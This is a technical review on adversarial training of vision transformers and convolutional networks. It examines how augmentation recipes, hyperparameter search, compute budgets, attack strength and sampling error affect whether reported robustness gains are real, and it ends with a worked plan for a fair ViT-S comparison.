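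The paper's main claim is that a ViT-L beats the best Wide-ResNet by 3.9 points, but the ViT-L was trained for 10,000 epochs and the Wide-ResNet for 2,000. When both are trained for 2,000 epochs, the lead is 1.1 points.

Wu and colleagues neither vary image augmentation nor describe it, so their results don't show whether RandAugment or CutMix would help when training already uses 50 million generated images. If the overfitting explanation is right, either should help very little.

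*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) has limited relevance here because it did not control for differences in augmentation or test adversarial training. It compared 36 ready-made models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks covered images with geometric masks, shifted colors or swapped in artistic renditions, without using gradients or a perturbation budget. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.16-point lower attack success rate. However, models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and the difference shrank to 0.46 points after accounting for model size. Because data and model size grow together in practice, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of the other when comparing published models.

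### A simplified theory

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* asks when a transformer can fit its perturbed training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. Its images have one patch that contains a signal $\mu$, which determines the class, and other patches of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is

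$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}.$$

If the perturbation budget is small compared with the signal, overfitting is harmless as long as $N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ stays above some constant, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The paper remarks that adding noise to images as augmentation raises $N$ but lowers the SNR. Quadrupling $N$ while halving the SNR, for example, would leave the product unchanged. This calculation is optimistic because the theorem assumes independent examples, and noisy copies of the same image are not independent.

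This only loosely resembles Li and Spratling's distinction between diversity and hardness. The model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, there are only two classes, and the synthetic experiments use at most 22 training examples. The remark concerns added noise, not crops, color changes or CutMix.

The theory may be more informative about early optimization. When the perturbation budget is larger but still below the signal strength, the attention weights stay close to their nearly uniform starting values. The transformer then acts as a linear classifier, which needs more data or a clearer signal and learns more slowly. If real transformers behave this way, starting with a weak attack could let attention develop before the full attack begins. But the theorem assumes a fixed budget and random starting weights, so it doesn't cover ε warm-up or clean initialization.

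### How far this carries over to transformers

On convolutional networks and small images, the evidence supports a combination of two explanations. Augmentation helps when robust overfitting hurts the model more than the added difficulty of fitting augmented data does, and larger networks can handle more of that difficulty. Weight averaging makes the benefit easier to see.

Early optimization matters more for transformers, which have failed outright without gradient clipping and done much better from clean initialization. But it can't fully explain when augmentation helps, because Mo and colleagues used both remedies and RandAugment still hurt their ViT-B, while MixUp and CutMix helped. They saw a similar pattern with Swin-B on Imagenette. They attribute this to RandAugment being too difficult for adversarial training. That suggests model capacity is the limit, though the loss of fine detail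 would also explain the result.

They also got their gains without weight averaging. Swin-S on ImageNet likewise improved before averaging, which added almost nothing more. Transformers may therefore not need averaging to benefit from augmentation. It may also be that these particular networks were large enough, or overfit fast enough, for the benefit to show without it.

The ImageNet results are weak evidence against the idea that heavy augmentation hurts robust accuracy because networks lack capacity. Heavy augmentation reduced robust accuracy more for XCiT-S12 than for the much smaller XCiT-N12, whereas a lack of capacity should hurt the smaller network more. But the two networks were trained on different numbers of classes, and a one-step training attack may have caused some of the reduction.

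Robust overfitting is the only explanation not yet tested directly on transformers. Li and Spratling expect their approach to work on transformers and on ImageNet, but they didn't test it on either. No study seems to have trained the same transformer with light and heavy augmentation and reported how much robust accuracy each run lost between its best checkpoint and its last. If the explanation holds, heavy augmentation should help most in a 300-epoch run on ImageNet alone, and much less in a 50-epoch run or with tens of millions of generated images.

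## The same recipe for every method, or the best recipe for each

If the right augmentation depends on the attack, the network and the length of training, a new method and its baseline may need different recipes. Researchers can compare them by training both with one recipe or by looking for the best recipe for each. The choice can change the size of the reported gain and sometimes its sign.

### Matched gain, tuned gain and interaction

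Let $A(m, r)$ be the accuracy of method $m$ under recipe $r$, and let $b$ be the baseline. A matched comparison uses the same recipe for both and gives the matched gain

$$G(r) = A(m, r) - A(b, r).$$

A tuned comparison gives each side the best recipe found for it. The tuned gain is

$$G^* = \max_r A(m, r) - \max_r A(b, r).$$

The interaction is the change in the matched gain from recipe $r_1$ to recipe $r_2$:

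$$I = G(r_2) - G(r_1).$$

If the interaction is zero for every pair of recipes, the method adds the same amount under any recipe, so the matched and tuned gains are equal. The choice of rule matters more as the interaction grows.

The two gains are also related when the interaction isn't zero. Let $r_b$ be the best recipe for the baseline and $r_m$ the best for the method. The method does at least as well under $r_m$ as under $r_b$, and the baseline does at least as well under $r_b$ as under $r_m$, so

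$$G(r_b) \le G^* \le G(r_m).$$

A matched comparison under the baseline's best recipe can therefore only understate the tuned gain, while one under the method's best recipe can only overstate it. (This applies to true accuracies, and noise in the measurements can break it.)

Many published comparisons follow neither rule. They pair the new method with a new recipe and take the baseline from an older paper. The difference they report is

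$$A(m, r_2) - A(b, r_1) = G(r_2) + \left[A(b, r_2) - A(b, r_1)\right].$$

The part in brackets is the improvement that the new recipe alone would have given the baseline, and it should not count toward the method's gain.

### The case for each rule

In a matched comparison, only the method differs. The comparison takes two runs, and another group can repeat it without knowing how hard the first group searched for good settings.

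A shared recipe can favor one method, just as it can favor one architecture. The standard recipe suits a standard-training baseline, and a new defense benefits from the recipe developed alongside it. Some settings also don't apply to every method. Standard training has no perturbation budget, so it cannot use the light recipe's ε warm-up.

A tuned comparison better matches the choice facing someone who wants a good model and can pick any recipe. It also stops a method from winning just because the shared recipe works badly for the other method. But the "best" recipe is only the best of those someone tried, and groups tend to search harder for their own method. Which recipe is best also depends on the measure, since the one with the highest clean accuracy may not have the highest robust accuracy. And the tuned gain doesn't show how sensitive a method is to its recipe, which matters to anyone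 who can't run a search.

### Pixel attacks that help or hurt

In a small experiment, Herrmann and colleagues showed how much a comparison can depend on whether every method gets the same recipe or each gets its best one. They trained the tiny ViT-Ti/16 with one RandAugment operation per image, at strengths of 0.1 and 0.4 (apparently on a different scale from the strength of 15 in their main recipe). At each strength, they compared standard training with training that added pixel attacks or pyramid attacks.

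| Clean accuracy, ViT-Ti/16 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.4 | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.58% | 64.27% | 64.27% |
| With pixel attacks | 64.66% | 62.78% | 64.66% |
| With pyramid attacks | 65.49% | 65.61% | 65.61% |
| Gain from pixel attacks | +1.08 | −1.49 | +0.39 |
| Gain from pyramid attacks | +1.91 | +1.34 | +1.34 |

Pixel attacks raise the accuracy of tiny transformers by 1.08 points with weak augmentation and lower it by 1.49 points with strong augmentation, an interaction of −2.57 points. Both comparisons are properly matched, so a group that ran only one could honestly report that pixel attacks help or hurt these models, depending on which augmentation it used.

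Standard training was more accurate with the stronger augmentation and pixel attacks with the weaker, and comparing them at those strengths gives a tuned gain of 0.39 points. With 50,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, so this gain could be chance, although the interaction between method and augmentation strength is much too large to be sampling error. Only two strengths were tested. Standard training might do better with even stronger augmentation, and pixel attacks with even weaker, so a wider search could erase the gain or increase it.

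Pyramid attacks improve accuracy under every comparison rule. Their accuracy barely depends on the strength, changing by 0.12 points, compared with 0.69 for standard training and 1.88 for pixel attacks. This stability is useful to someone with compute for only one run, but it doesn't increase the gain when each method is tuned.

The recipe also affects the lead of pyramid attacks over pixel attacks. The lead is 0.83 points at the weaker strength, 2.83 at the stronger one and 0.95 when each method uses its better setting. In Herrmann and colleagues' main experiments on ViT-B, every method uses the same RandAugment setting, taken from work on standard training, and pyramid attacks lead by 1.29 points. Some of that lead could come from a recipe that is too strong for pixel attacks. The effect is probably smaller on ViT-B, which has far more capacity and did gain accuracy from pixel attacks.

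Pixel attacks helped ViT-Ti/16 on most out-of-distribution test sets at both augmentation strengths, but by very different amounts. On ImageNet-R, they added 8.86 points with the weaker augmentation and 4.76 with the stronger one, and beat pyramid attacks both times. On ImageNet-C, they reduced the error by 4.69 and 0.43, respectively. The best recipe for pyramid attacks depends on the test set. The stronger augmentation gave slightly higher clean accuracy, while the weaker one did better on all four out-of-distribution sets that Herrmann and colleagues report for this model.

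### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The same arithmetic applies to losses, such as the clean accuracy that a model loses through adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues trained four architectures with standard and adversarial training, using both the standard recipe and the light one for each. For XCiT-S12, standard training reached 80.53% clean accuracy with the standard recipe and 78.96% with the light one. Adversarial training reached 71.68% with the standard recipe and 72.34% with the light one.

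| Clean accuracy lost to adversarial training | Standard recipe for both | Light recipe for both | Best recipe for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 8.85 | 6.62 | 8.19 |
| DeiT-S | 8.31 | 6.58 | 7.81 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 10.96 | 9.58 | 10.68 |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 6.06 | 8.23 |

For XCiT-S12, the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training appears 2.23 points smaller under the light recipe than under the standard recipe. Only 0.66 of those points come from a better robust model. The other 1.57 come from a worse standard model, which nobody who wanted clean accuracy would use. For someone choosing between a robust model and a standard one, the relevant loss is the 8.19 points in the last column.

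Matching the recipes can also change how the architectures rank by lost clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-T loses the least of the four when both methods use the light recipe, but slightly more than XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S when each method uses its best recipe.

Even the last column depends on how good the standard models are. The XCiT paper reports 82.0% for XCiT-S12, and using that figure would raise the model's drop in clean accuracy to 9.66 points. DeiT-S reached only 74.61% here, compared with about 77% in the standard training run by Bai and colleagues, so its drop is probably closer to ten points than to eight. Debenedetti and colleagues write that adversarial training sacrifices about 10% of clean accuracy. Their three XCiT models lost between 7.7 and 8.9 points against separate standard runs of 100 epochs, which is about a tenth of the original accuracy.

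For robust accuracy, the choice of recipe matters when researchers compare one defense with another.

### Early stopping and weight decay on CIFAR-10

The best-documented case is the comparison between PGD training and TRADES, where most of TRADES's apparent gain came from the stopping point. When Rice and colleagues used early stopping for PGD training too, its robust error was 42.3% under the attack used in the TRADES paper, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES. Under their own slightly stronger attack, the errors were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

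Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone can match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD training. That conclusion goes too far for TRADES, because the two methods also differed in other settings. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that the TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005. (Both values are for SGD, so they are not comparable with the AdamW values in transformer recipes.) The two setups also used different methods for choosing the attack's random starting point and for handling batch normalization during the attack.

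Training settings commonly differed between papers. Pang and colleagues list the settings of 21 adversarial training papers on CIFAR-10. Nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256.

They then trained both methods at two of these weight decays on WRN-34-10, a Wide-ResNet, with the same treatment of batch normalization. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

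| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 | Gain from higher weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.72% | 52.19% | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% | 2.89 |
| Gain from TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 | |

TRADES is ahead at both weight decays. Both methods do better at 0.0005, so TRADES leads by 1.64 points when each uses the better of the two settings. The interaction is only −0.58 points, so comparing the methods at the same weight decay gives roughly the right answer at either value. Comparing them at different weight decays gives badly wrong answers. TRADES with its original weight decay is 1.25 points behind PGD training with the higher one, which is the kind of comparison Rice and colleagues appear to have made. TRADES with the higher weight decay is 5.11 points ahead of PGD training with the lower one, but 3.47 of those points come from the weight decay.

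More tuning narrows the gap further. Pang and colleagues also varied label smoothing, the activation function and batch normalization. The best of their nine PGD settings on this network reached 53.01% and the best of five TRADES settings reached 53.88%, a lead of 0.87 points. They didn't report TRADES with label smoothing on this network, so PGD training had a slight advantage in the search. TRADES also has about two points lower clean accuracy than PGD training when both use a weight decay of 0.0005.

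"Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" reports in its abstract that a "slightly different" weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. That figure comes from ten-step PGD and compares weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.0005, which differ by a factor of five. Under AutoAttack the drop is 5.76 points, which is more than the difference between most competing methods. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.87% and 86.14% across the three weight decays tested. A group that chose its weight decay by clean accuracy would have picked 0.0002 and lost 3.47 points of robust accuracy.

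Pang and colleagues recommend either tuning the settings carefully on validation data or following a long-tested setup, advice that supports both rules. They warn that their own baseline recipe may not carry over to other datasets. It would also be a poor choice for transformers. On their ResNet-18, ε warm-up made no difference and AdamW was six points worse than SGD. But ε warm-up clearly helped XCiT-N12, and the strongest ImageNet transformers used AdamW.

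A training setting that decides one comparison may not matter in another. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that early stopping on CIFAR-10 selected a checkpoint near epoch 87 of 400 when training used only real images. With 20 million generated images, the best model came at the end of training. Stopping one method early and running the other to the end would therefore be a serious error when training on only real images, but almost harmless with the generated ones.

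### A faster method on a weak baseline

*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) provides a good test of matched comparison on transformers. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who trained ViT-B on generated images.) Its method, AGAT, reduces the computation needed for adversarial training by discarding patches as they pass through the network. Each self-attention layer adds up how much attention each patch receives from the others and keeps the patches with the highest totals. With 90% kept per layer, the last of ViT-Base's 12 layers processes only 31% of the patches, and total computation falls by more than 40%. At test time the model uses all patches.

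The baseline is Fast AT, which trains on adversarial examples made by a one-step attack from a random starting point. Both methods ran for 300 epochs with AdamW and a schedule modeled on DeiT and Swin, and presumably used those recipes' heavy augmentation. The table shows robust accuracy against 100-step PGD at 4/255.

| Model | Fast AT | AGAT | Gain | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
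| ViT-Tiny | 31.20% | 31.04% | −0.16 | 20 → 13 |
| ViT-Small | 33.82% | 33.40% | −0.42 | 47 → 32 |
| ViT-Base | 33.39% | 34.78% | +1.39 | 86 → 56 |

Wu and colleagues mainly claim that AGAT matches the baseline's robustness in 65% of the training time, and this matched comparison supports that claim. They also claim to match the best results on ImageNet, which is much harder to defend at this budget. Bai and colleagues had already reached 40.32% accuracy against 100-step PGD after only 100 epochs with DeiT-S, which has the same architecture as ViT-Small. That is 6.5 points above the Fast AT baseline, with nearly the same clean accuracy. DeiT-S later reached 37.90% under AutoAttack, a harder test, after 110 epochs with the light recipe.

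The 1.39-point gain on ViT-Base would probably disappear with a better recipe. When Wu and colleagues repeated a baseline run three times, training was very unstable and accuracy sometimes fell to zero. Dropping patches stabilized training, as did ordinary dropout after the attention layers. They also tested two other transformer families, CaiT and LeViT. In all three families, the largest model was less robust than a smaller one under Fast AT. AGAT made the three largest models more robust but made five of the six smaller models less robust. We would expect this if AGAT mostly repairs failing baseline runs, which clean initialization or a two-step attack might also do.

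The noise makes small gains even harder to interpret. For ViT-Base at 2/255, Wu and colleagues report 50.06% for the baseline and 51.11% for AGAT in one table, but 49.26% and 50.02% in another. The differences between the tables are about as large as AGAT's gain over the baseline.

AGAT should still save computation under any recipe, because discarding patches reduces the computation in each step. A shorter schedule can save more, though. Training ViT-Small for 300 epochs takes 32 hours with AGAT and 47 with Fast AT, so the AGAT run takes as long as about 204 epochs of Fast AT, nearly twice the length of the light recipe's run. The two savings might well combine, but nobody seems to have tested whether a ViT-Small with 38% robust accuracy can lose 40% of its computation with as little harm as one with 34%.

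### What RobustBench ranks

Leaderboards don't avoid the problem, even though each group submits the best model it can train. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench partly to identify the most successful ideas in training robust models, but a model's rank depends on more than the idea it introduces.

The CIFAR-10 table in the RobustBench package, as of May 2026, shows how much robust accuracy depends on factors other than the training method, such as training data and network size. Croce and colleagues list each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and architecture, but not its recipe. Gowal and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) has two entries that use the same network. The one trained with extra data is 13th, with 65.87% robust accuracy, and the one trained without it is 47th, with 57.14%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*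 is fifth with a large Wide-ResNet and tenth with a smaller one, whose robust accuracy is 3.38 points lower.

This table also ranks PGD training above TRADES, the reverse of their order under matched settings. The early-stopped PGD model from Rice and colleagues is 62nd with 53.42%, and the original TRADES model is 64th with 53.08%. But the PGD model is twice as wide, and the weight decays probably differ too. When Pang and colleagues trained the wider network with both methods, using a weight decay of 0.0005 and the same treatment of batch normalization, TRADES was ahead by 0.96 points.

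A leaderboard is therefore a kind of tuned comparison in which the architecture, the data and the amount of search vary along with the method. It is reliable for choosing a robust model to download. To credit a method for a result, a reader has to find two entries that differ only in the method, but the table doesn't contain the information needed to check that.

The ImageNet leaderboard has the same limitation. XCiT-S12 beat the leading model of its time when trained with the light recipe. With the standard recipe and the same training loss, it would have scored 9.4 points below that model.

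## Planning and measuring a fair comparison

The choice between a matched and a tuned comparison determines which runs to compare. Researchers must also decide how many recipes to try for each method, how much computation each run may use, which attack to test with, and how large a difference must be to count as an improvement.

### Why the best of many trials keeps rising

If a tenth of the recipes in a search space are good, one random trial has a 10% chance of finding a good one, five trials have a 41% chance and twenty have an 88% chance. Let $F(v)$ be the share of recipes that score at most $v$. The best of $n$ random trials scores at most $v$ only if every trial does, which has probability $F(v)^n$. The expected best score therefore rises with $n$, even though the method stays the same.

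Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, used this formula to show how the size of a search affects its result. They recommend reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials up to the number run, which needs no extra training. In one experiment, they trained two text classifiers with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, had the higher expected score for searches of up to about 10 trials, and a convolutional network did better beyond that. Two groups with different search budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is better, even if neither made a mistake.

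Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that Dodge and colleagues' estimate is too low on average, and gave an unbiased one. With the scores of $B$ completed trials sorted as $V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(B)}$, it is

$$\hat\theta_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, V_{(j)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $V_{(j)}$ is the best of $n$ different trials drawn at random from the $B$.

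The sixteen augmentation combinations that Debenedetti and colleagues tried on XCiT-N12 make a good example. Their robust accuracies ranged from 32.40% to 39.22%, and the formula gives these values for a group that tries only some of them:

| Combinations tried | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best robust accuracy | 36.70% | 37.83% | 38.56% | 39.03% | 39.22% |

A group that tried four combinations for its own method and one for the baseline would expect a gain of 1.9 points even if the two methods were identical.

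Part of such a gain can be noise. Suppose ten recipes are equally good, but results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the top-scoring recipe will look about 0.46 points better than it is.

Error bars on these curves are commonly computed with the bootstrap, which resamples the completed trials many times. In simulations with 50 trials, Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once $n$ reached 20. On ImageNet, where a group may have run only five or six trials per method, listing every trial is more honest than drawing a curve.

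Steiner and colleagues showed how much the result of a small search depends on luck. They trained transformers from scratch on two small datasets, one of pet photographs and one of satellite images, and varied the training length, learning rate, weight decay, dropout and augmentation. One grid had 1,920 combinations. They then simulated a random search by drawing configurations that fit within a given compute budget, and plotted the median of 1,000 such samples with a band covering 90% of them. Results from scratch varied widely, so a few trials could easily end with a poor model, whereas fine-tuning a recommended pretrained model usually gave a good result within a few attempts. If adversarial training behaves similarly, comparisons that start from random weights need larger searches than those that use clean initialization.

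### What an equal search includes

Both methods should get the same ranges for the settings they share and the same total computation for the search. If the new method has its own settings, such as a perturbation radius, trials of those settings should count toward that total. This makes the search harder for a method with many settings, but anyone who adopts the method faces the same difficulty.

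A recipe taken from an earlier paper benefits from the search that produced it. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on their 100-class subset to find the light recipe, then compared it with a standard recipe that nobody had tuned for adversarial training. Retesting on the full dataset removed most of the effect of luck on their result, but they did not search equally for a better version of the standard recipe. Such a search might have found a better weight decay or a gentler start for heavy augmentation.

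Steiner and colleagues point out that comparisons across papers are noisy because details such as the exact augmentation code, test-time preprocessing and dataset splits are hard to control. Retraining the baseline in the same code as the new method, instead of copying its accuracy from an earlier paper, removes these differences.

### Choosing recipes and checkpoints on held-out images

Researchers should rank the trials in a search on images outside the test set. With ImageNet, they usually report results on the public validation set, which leaves no separate set for choosing a model. Steiner and colleagues therefore set aside 1% of the training images, about 13,000, for model selection.

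Checkpoint selection needs the same care, because keeping the best of many checkpoints is also a search. Debenedetti and colleagues chose theirs by FGSM accuracy on the test images. This probably inflated their test results only slightly, since neighboring checkpoints are similar, but selecting on held-out training images would have avoided the problem.

Held-out images are unreliable for selecting a model that has already trained on them. Steiner and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which contains the ordinary ImageNet training images, including those they had held out. Large models on long schedules memorized the held-out images, so their scores on these no longer tracked their test accuracy. Selecting on ImageNet-V2 instead solved the problem.

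The same problem arises with clean initialization. Weights downloaded from a model library were usually trained on all the ImageNet training images, including any that a later group holds out. That group can either repeat the standard training without the held-out images or select checkpoints on ImageNet-V2. Nobody seems to have measured how much memorized clean images distort the choice of a robust checkpoint, but a comparison of random and clean initialization should not depend on the size of that effect.

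The attack used for selection should be stronger than the training attack, but it need not be the full AutoAttack. A 100-step attack on 5,000 held-out images takes 500,000 forward and backward passes, while one ImageNet epoch of two-step adversarial training takes about 3.8 million. Running the attack every ten epochs would add a little over 1% to the training compute.

### Equal computation

Singh, Croce and Hein measured computation in forward and backward passes, which is a convenient unit. Standard training takes one pass per batch, and plain adversarial training with a $k$-step attack takes $k + 1$. Herrmann and colleagues use a five-step attack and train on both the clean and the adversarial images, so their method takes about seven passes for each pass of the standard baseline.

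Researchers can match two methods by epochs, passes or time:

- **Epochs.** Both methods see every image equally often, but the one with more attack steps uses more computation.
- **Passes.** Both methods use about the same computation, and another group can check the count without owning the same hardware.
- **Time.** This measures what a user waits for, including data loading and idle processors, but it depends on the machine.

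Training time can rise much less than computation. XCiT-L12 needs 3.9 times as many arithmetic operations per image as XCiT-S12, but Debenedetti and colleagues trained it in only twice the time (39 hours instead of 19.5) on the same 64 TPU cores. The larger model probably made better use of the hardware. Comparing only these times would understate how much longer the larger model would take than the smaller one on a machine that the smaller model already keeps busy.

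A baseline that gets extra passes should also be allowed to use them effectively, most obviously by training for more epochs. Herrmann and colleagues say in a single sentence that extra epochs did not help their baseline, but they give no accuracies or training lengths. If their method trains for 300 epochs, a baseline with the same number of passes would train for 2,100.

They also do not say whether they changed the augmentation for the longer runs. Longer standard training generally needs stronger augmentation, so a baseline that keeps its 300-epoch recipe may stop improving because of the recipe. DeiT III later got better results from ViT-B, so the architecture had not reached its limit. A convincing control would retune the augmentation and set the learning-rate schedule for the full training length, because continuing a finished run starts from a learning rate that has already fallen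 almost to zero.

A defense may benefit more from using the extra passes for a stronger training attack. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-L12 with a one-step attack and a two-step attack, and it reached 43.78% and 47.60% respectively under AutoAttack. The second step increased the number of passes from two to three and added 3.82 points, more than many new methods gain. Researchers who compare a two-step method with a one-step baseline could mistake this gain for an effect of the method.

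Dodge and colleagues also plotted their curves against time instead of trials, comparing three ways of representing words for a sentiment classifier. The one that needed the least compute was best for searches of under two hours. Taking features from a pretrained language model was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model as well was better with ten days. A comparison at a single time budget would have shown only one of these results.

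### Checking that the attack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first, APGD-CE, raises the cross-entropy loss. The second, a targeted version of APGD, pushes each image towards particular wrong classes. The third is FAB, and the last is the gradient-free Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack.

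The attack set includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, because a model's gradients can be misleading. A gradient attack then misses harmful perturbations, and the model looks robust when it is not. If Square Attack breaks many images that survived the gradient attacks, the gradients are suspect.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran this check on XCiT-S12. Of 5,000 test images, the model still classified 2,345 correctly after both versions of APGD. FAB caused an error on one of these and Square Attack on none, so there was no sign of misleading gradients. The remaining 2,344 images give a robust accuracy of 46.9%, but the paper reports 41.78% for this model, so the counts may come from another run or contain an error. The researchers also raised the perturbation budget step by step, and accuracy fell steadily to about 0% at 16/255. A large enough perturbation can destroy any image,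 so if accuracy had leveled off well above zero, the attack would have been failing.

Adding steps to an attack until the accuracy stops falling is a much weaker check. XCiT-S12's accuracy was 49.16% against five-step PGD and 48.69% against 100-step PGD, but AutoAttack lowered it to 41.78%. PGD had converged without finding successful perturbations for many images that had them. (The caption for the PGD results gives a budget of 8/255, but the accuracies fit 4/255.)

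A weak attack can also put two models in the wrong order:

| Test at 4/255 | XCiT-M12 | XCiT-L12, one-step training | Lead of XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 51.50% | 52.22% | +0.72 |
| APGD-CE | 47.58% | 46.14% | −1.44 |
| AutoAttack | 45.24% | 43.78% | −1.46 |

PGD and APGD-CE both use gradients to raise the loss, but APGD-CE adapts its step size and runs for 100 steps with several restarts. XCiT-L12 was less robust under APGD-CE than it had appeared under PGD, probably because training against a single step had made it resistant to short attacks in particular. If Debenedetti and colleagues had evaluated only with ten-step PGD, they would have published a less robust model as the better one. They noticed the discrepancy and retrained XCiT-L12 with two steps, after which it was the more robust model under AutoAttack as well.

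Problems show up earlier in training accuracy. When Debenedetti and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 8/255 with one-step training, they found strong label leaking, which a two-step attack fixed. Logging clean and adversarial accuracy during training adds almost no overhead, and if adversarial accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, the run has a problem.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes testing by attack more broadly. A robust accuracy figure holds only for one attack, one way of measuring perturbations and one perturbation budget, and attacks in actual use may match none of these. Testing also needs labeled images and a lot of time. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on an H100 processor to test one large Swin transformer on 1,000 images.

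Their alternative computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and measures how well the edges in this gradient map match the edges in the image. They tend to match on robust models. With ten unlabeled images, the method ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds. Across eight test conditions, it put about 84% of model pairs in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did, compared with 50% for guessing.

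That is useful for sorting a large collection of models, as Wang and colleagues propose, but not for crediting a method with one or two points. Method comparisons usually involve close pairs, and the score ranks roughly one pair in six incorrectly overall. Wang and colleagues also judge the score by its agreement with attack-based rankings, so it cannot yet show that those rankings are mistaken. For the 14 classifiers, AutoAttack at 4/255 and 50-step PGD at 8/255 agreed on 88 of 91 pairs (96.7%). PGD can evidently rank very different models well and still fail on a close pair such as the two XCiTs.

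Criticism of fixed budgets and norms is a good reason to add a second test, such as an $\ell_2$ attack that neither method trained on. ConvNeXt-T, for example, did worse on that kind of test when trained with heavy augmentation.

### Sampling error and paired images

Even a perfect attack leaves sampling error, because the test images are a sample. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

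$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

XCiT-S12's 41.78% on 5,000 images has a standard error of 0.70 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 40.4% to 43.1%. Testing on all 50,000 validation images would reduce the standard error to 0.22 points but take ten times as long.

The error of a difference between two models is often smaller than these figures suggest, because both models face the same images. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first model classifies correctly under attack and $c$ the number that only the second does. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

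$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

XCiT-S12 lost 1.18 points of robust accuracy with Random Erasing, which is equivalent to 59 of 5,000 images. Debenedetti and colleagues do not report how many images the two models disagreed on, so the counts below are hypothetical.

| Only without Random Erasing correct ($b$) | Only with it correct ($c$) | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
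|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.55 to 1.81 |
| 309 | 250 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 2.11 |
| 559 | 500 | 0.65 | −0.10 to 2.46 |

The interval excludes zero if the models disagree on fewer than about 900 images. If their errors were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 2,400 images, and the standard error would be 0.98.

The CutMix checkpoints that Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 give some idea of the real number of disagreements. Each checkpoint made about 888 errors that the others did not, so two of them would disagree on at least 1,776 of the roughly 10,000 images, or 888 out of 5,000. Two separately trained networks would probably disagree more often than two checkpoints from one run. The Random Erasing gap could therefore easily be due to chance, and the evidence for leaving Random Erasing out of the recipe is weak.

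### Variation between training runs

The paired formula compares two finished models. It does not cover what would happen if someone trained both again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the images, the augmentations and any random starting weights. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and each method has $r$ runs, the error of the gain is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{r}}.$$

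Good estimates of $\sigma$ for adversarially trained transformers on ImageNet are hard to find. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues' values on CIFAR-10 were 0.24 and 0.39 points, so 0.3 is a plausible guess. The middle row of the table above has a paired error of 0.47 points. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and one run per method, the total error rises to 0.64 points, and the interval for the Random Erasing gap runs from −0.06 to 2.42. With three runs per method, the interval would run from 0.14 to 2.22 if the average gap stayed the same.

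An interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines four accuracies instead of two. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and one run per cell, seed variation alone gives it a standard error of 0.6 points. Three runs per cell reduce this to 0.35, so an interaction smaller than about 0.7 points would be hard to distinguish from noise.

Clean initialization hides some of this variation. If every run starts from the same downloaded weights, the seeds change only the adversarial phase. The result then holds for that one starting model, and another model trained with the same standard recipe might give a somewhat different result.

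### A worked plan for ViT-S

Suppose a group has a new training loss for ViT-S and wants to know whether it beats plain adversarial training. Both methods use a two-step attack at 4/255, so each takes three passes per batch. The group varies the method, the augmentation (basic or heavy), the initialization (random or clean), and the number of epochs (50 or 300), which makes sixteen cells, eight for each method.

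Every cell uses AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.001, a ten-epoch warm-up for both the learning rate and the perturbation budget, and gradient clipping at 1. These settings protect the early epochs, when many transformer runs have failed. Weight decay has to vary because 0.5 helped when training started from random weights with basic augmentation, but did serious harm when it started from clean initialization with heavy augmentation. The group tries 0.05 and 0.5 in every short cell and uses the better value for the corresponding long run.

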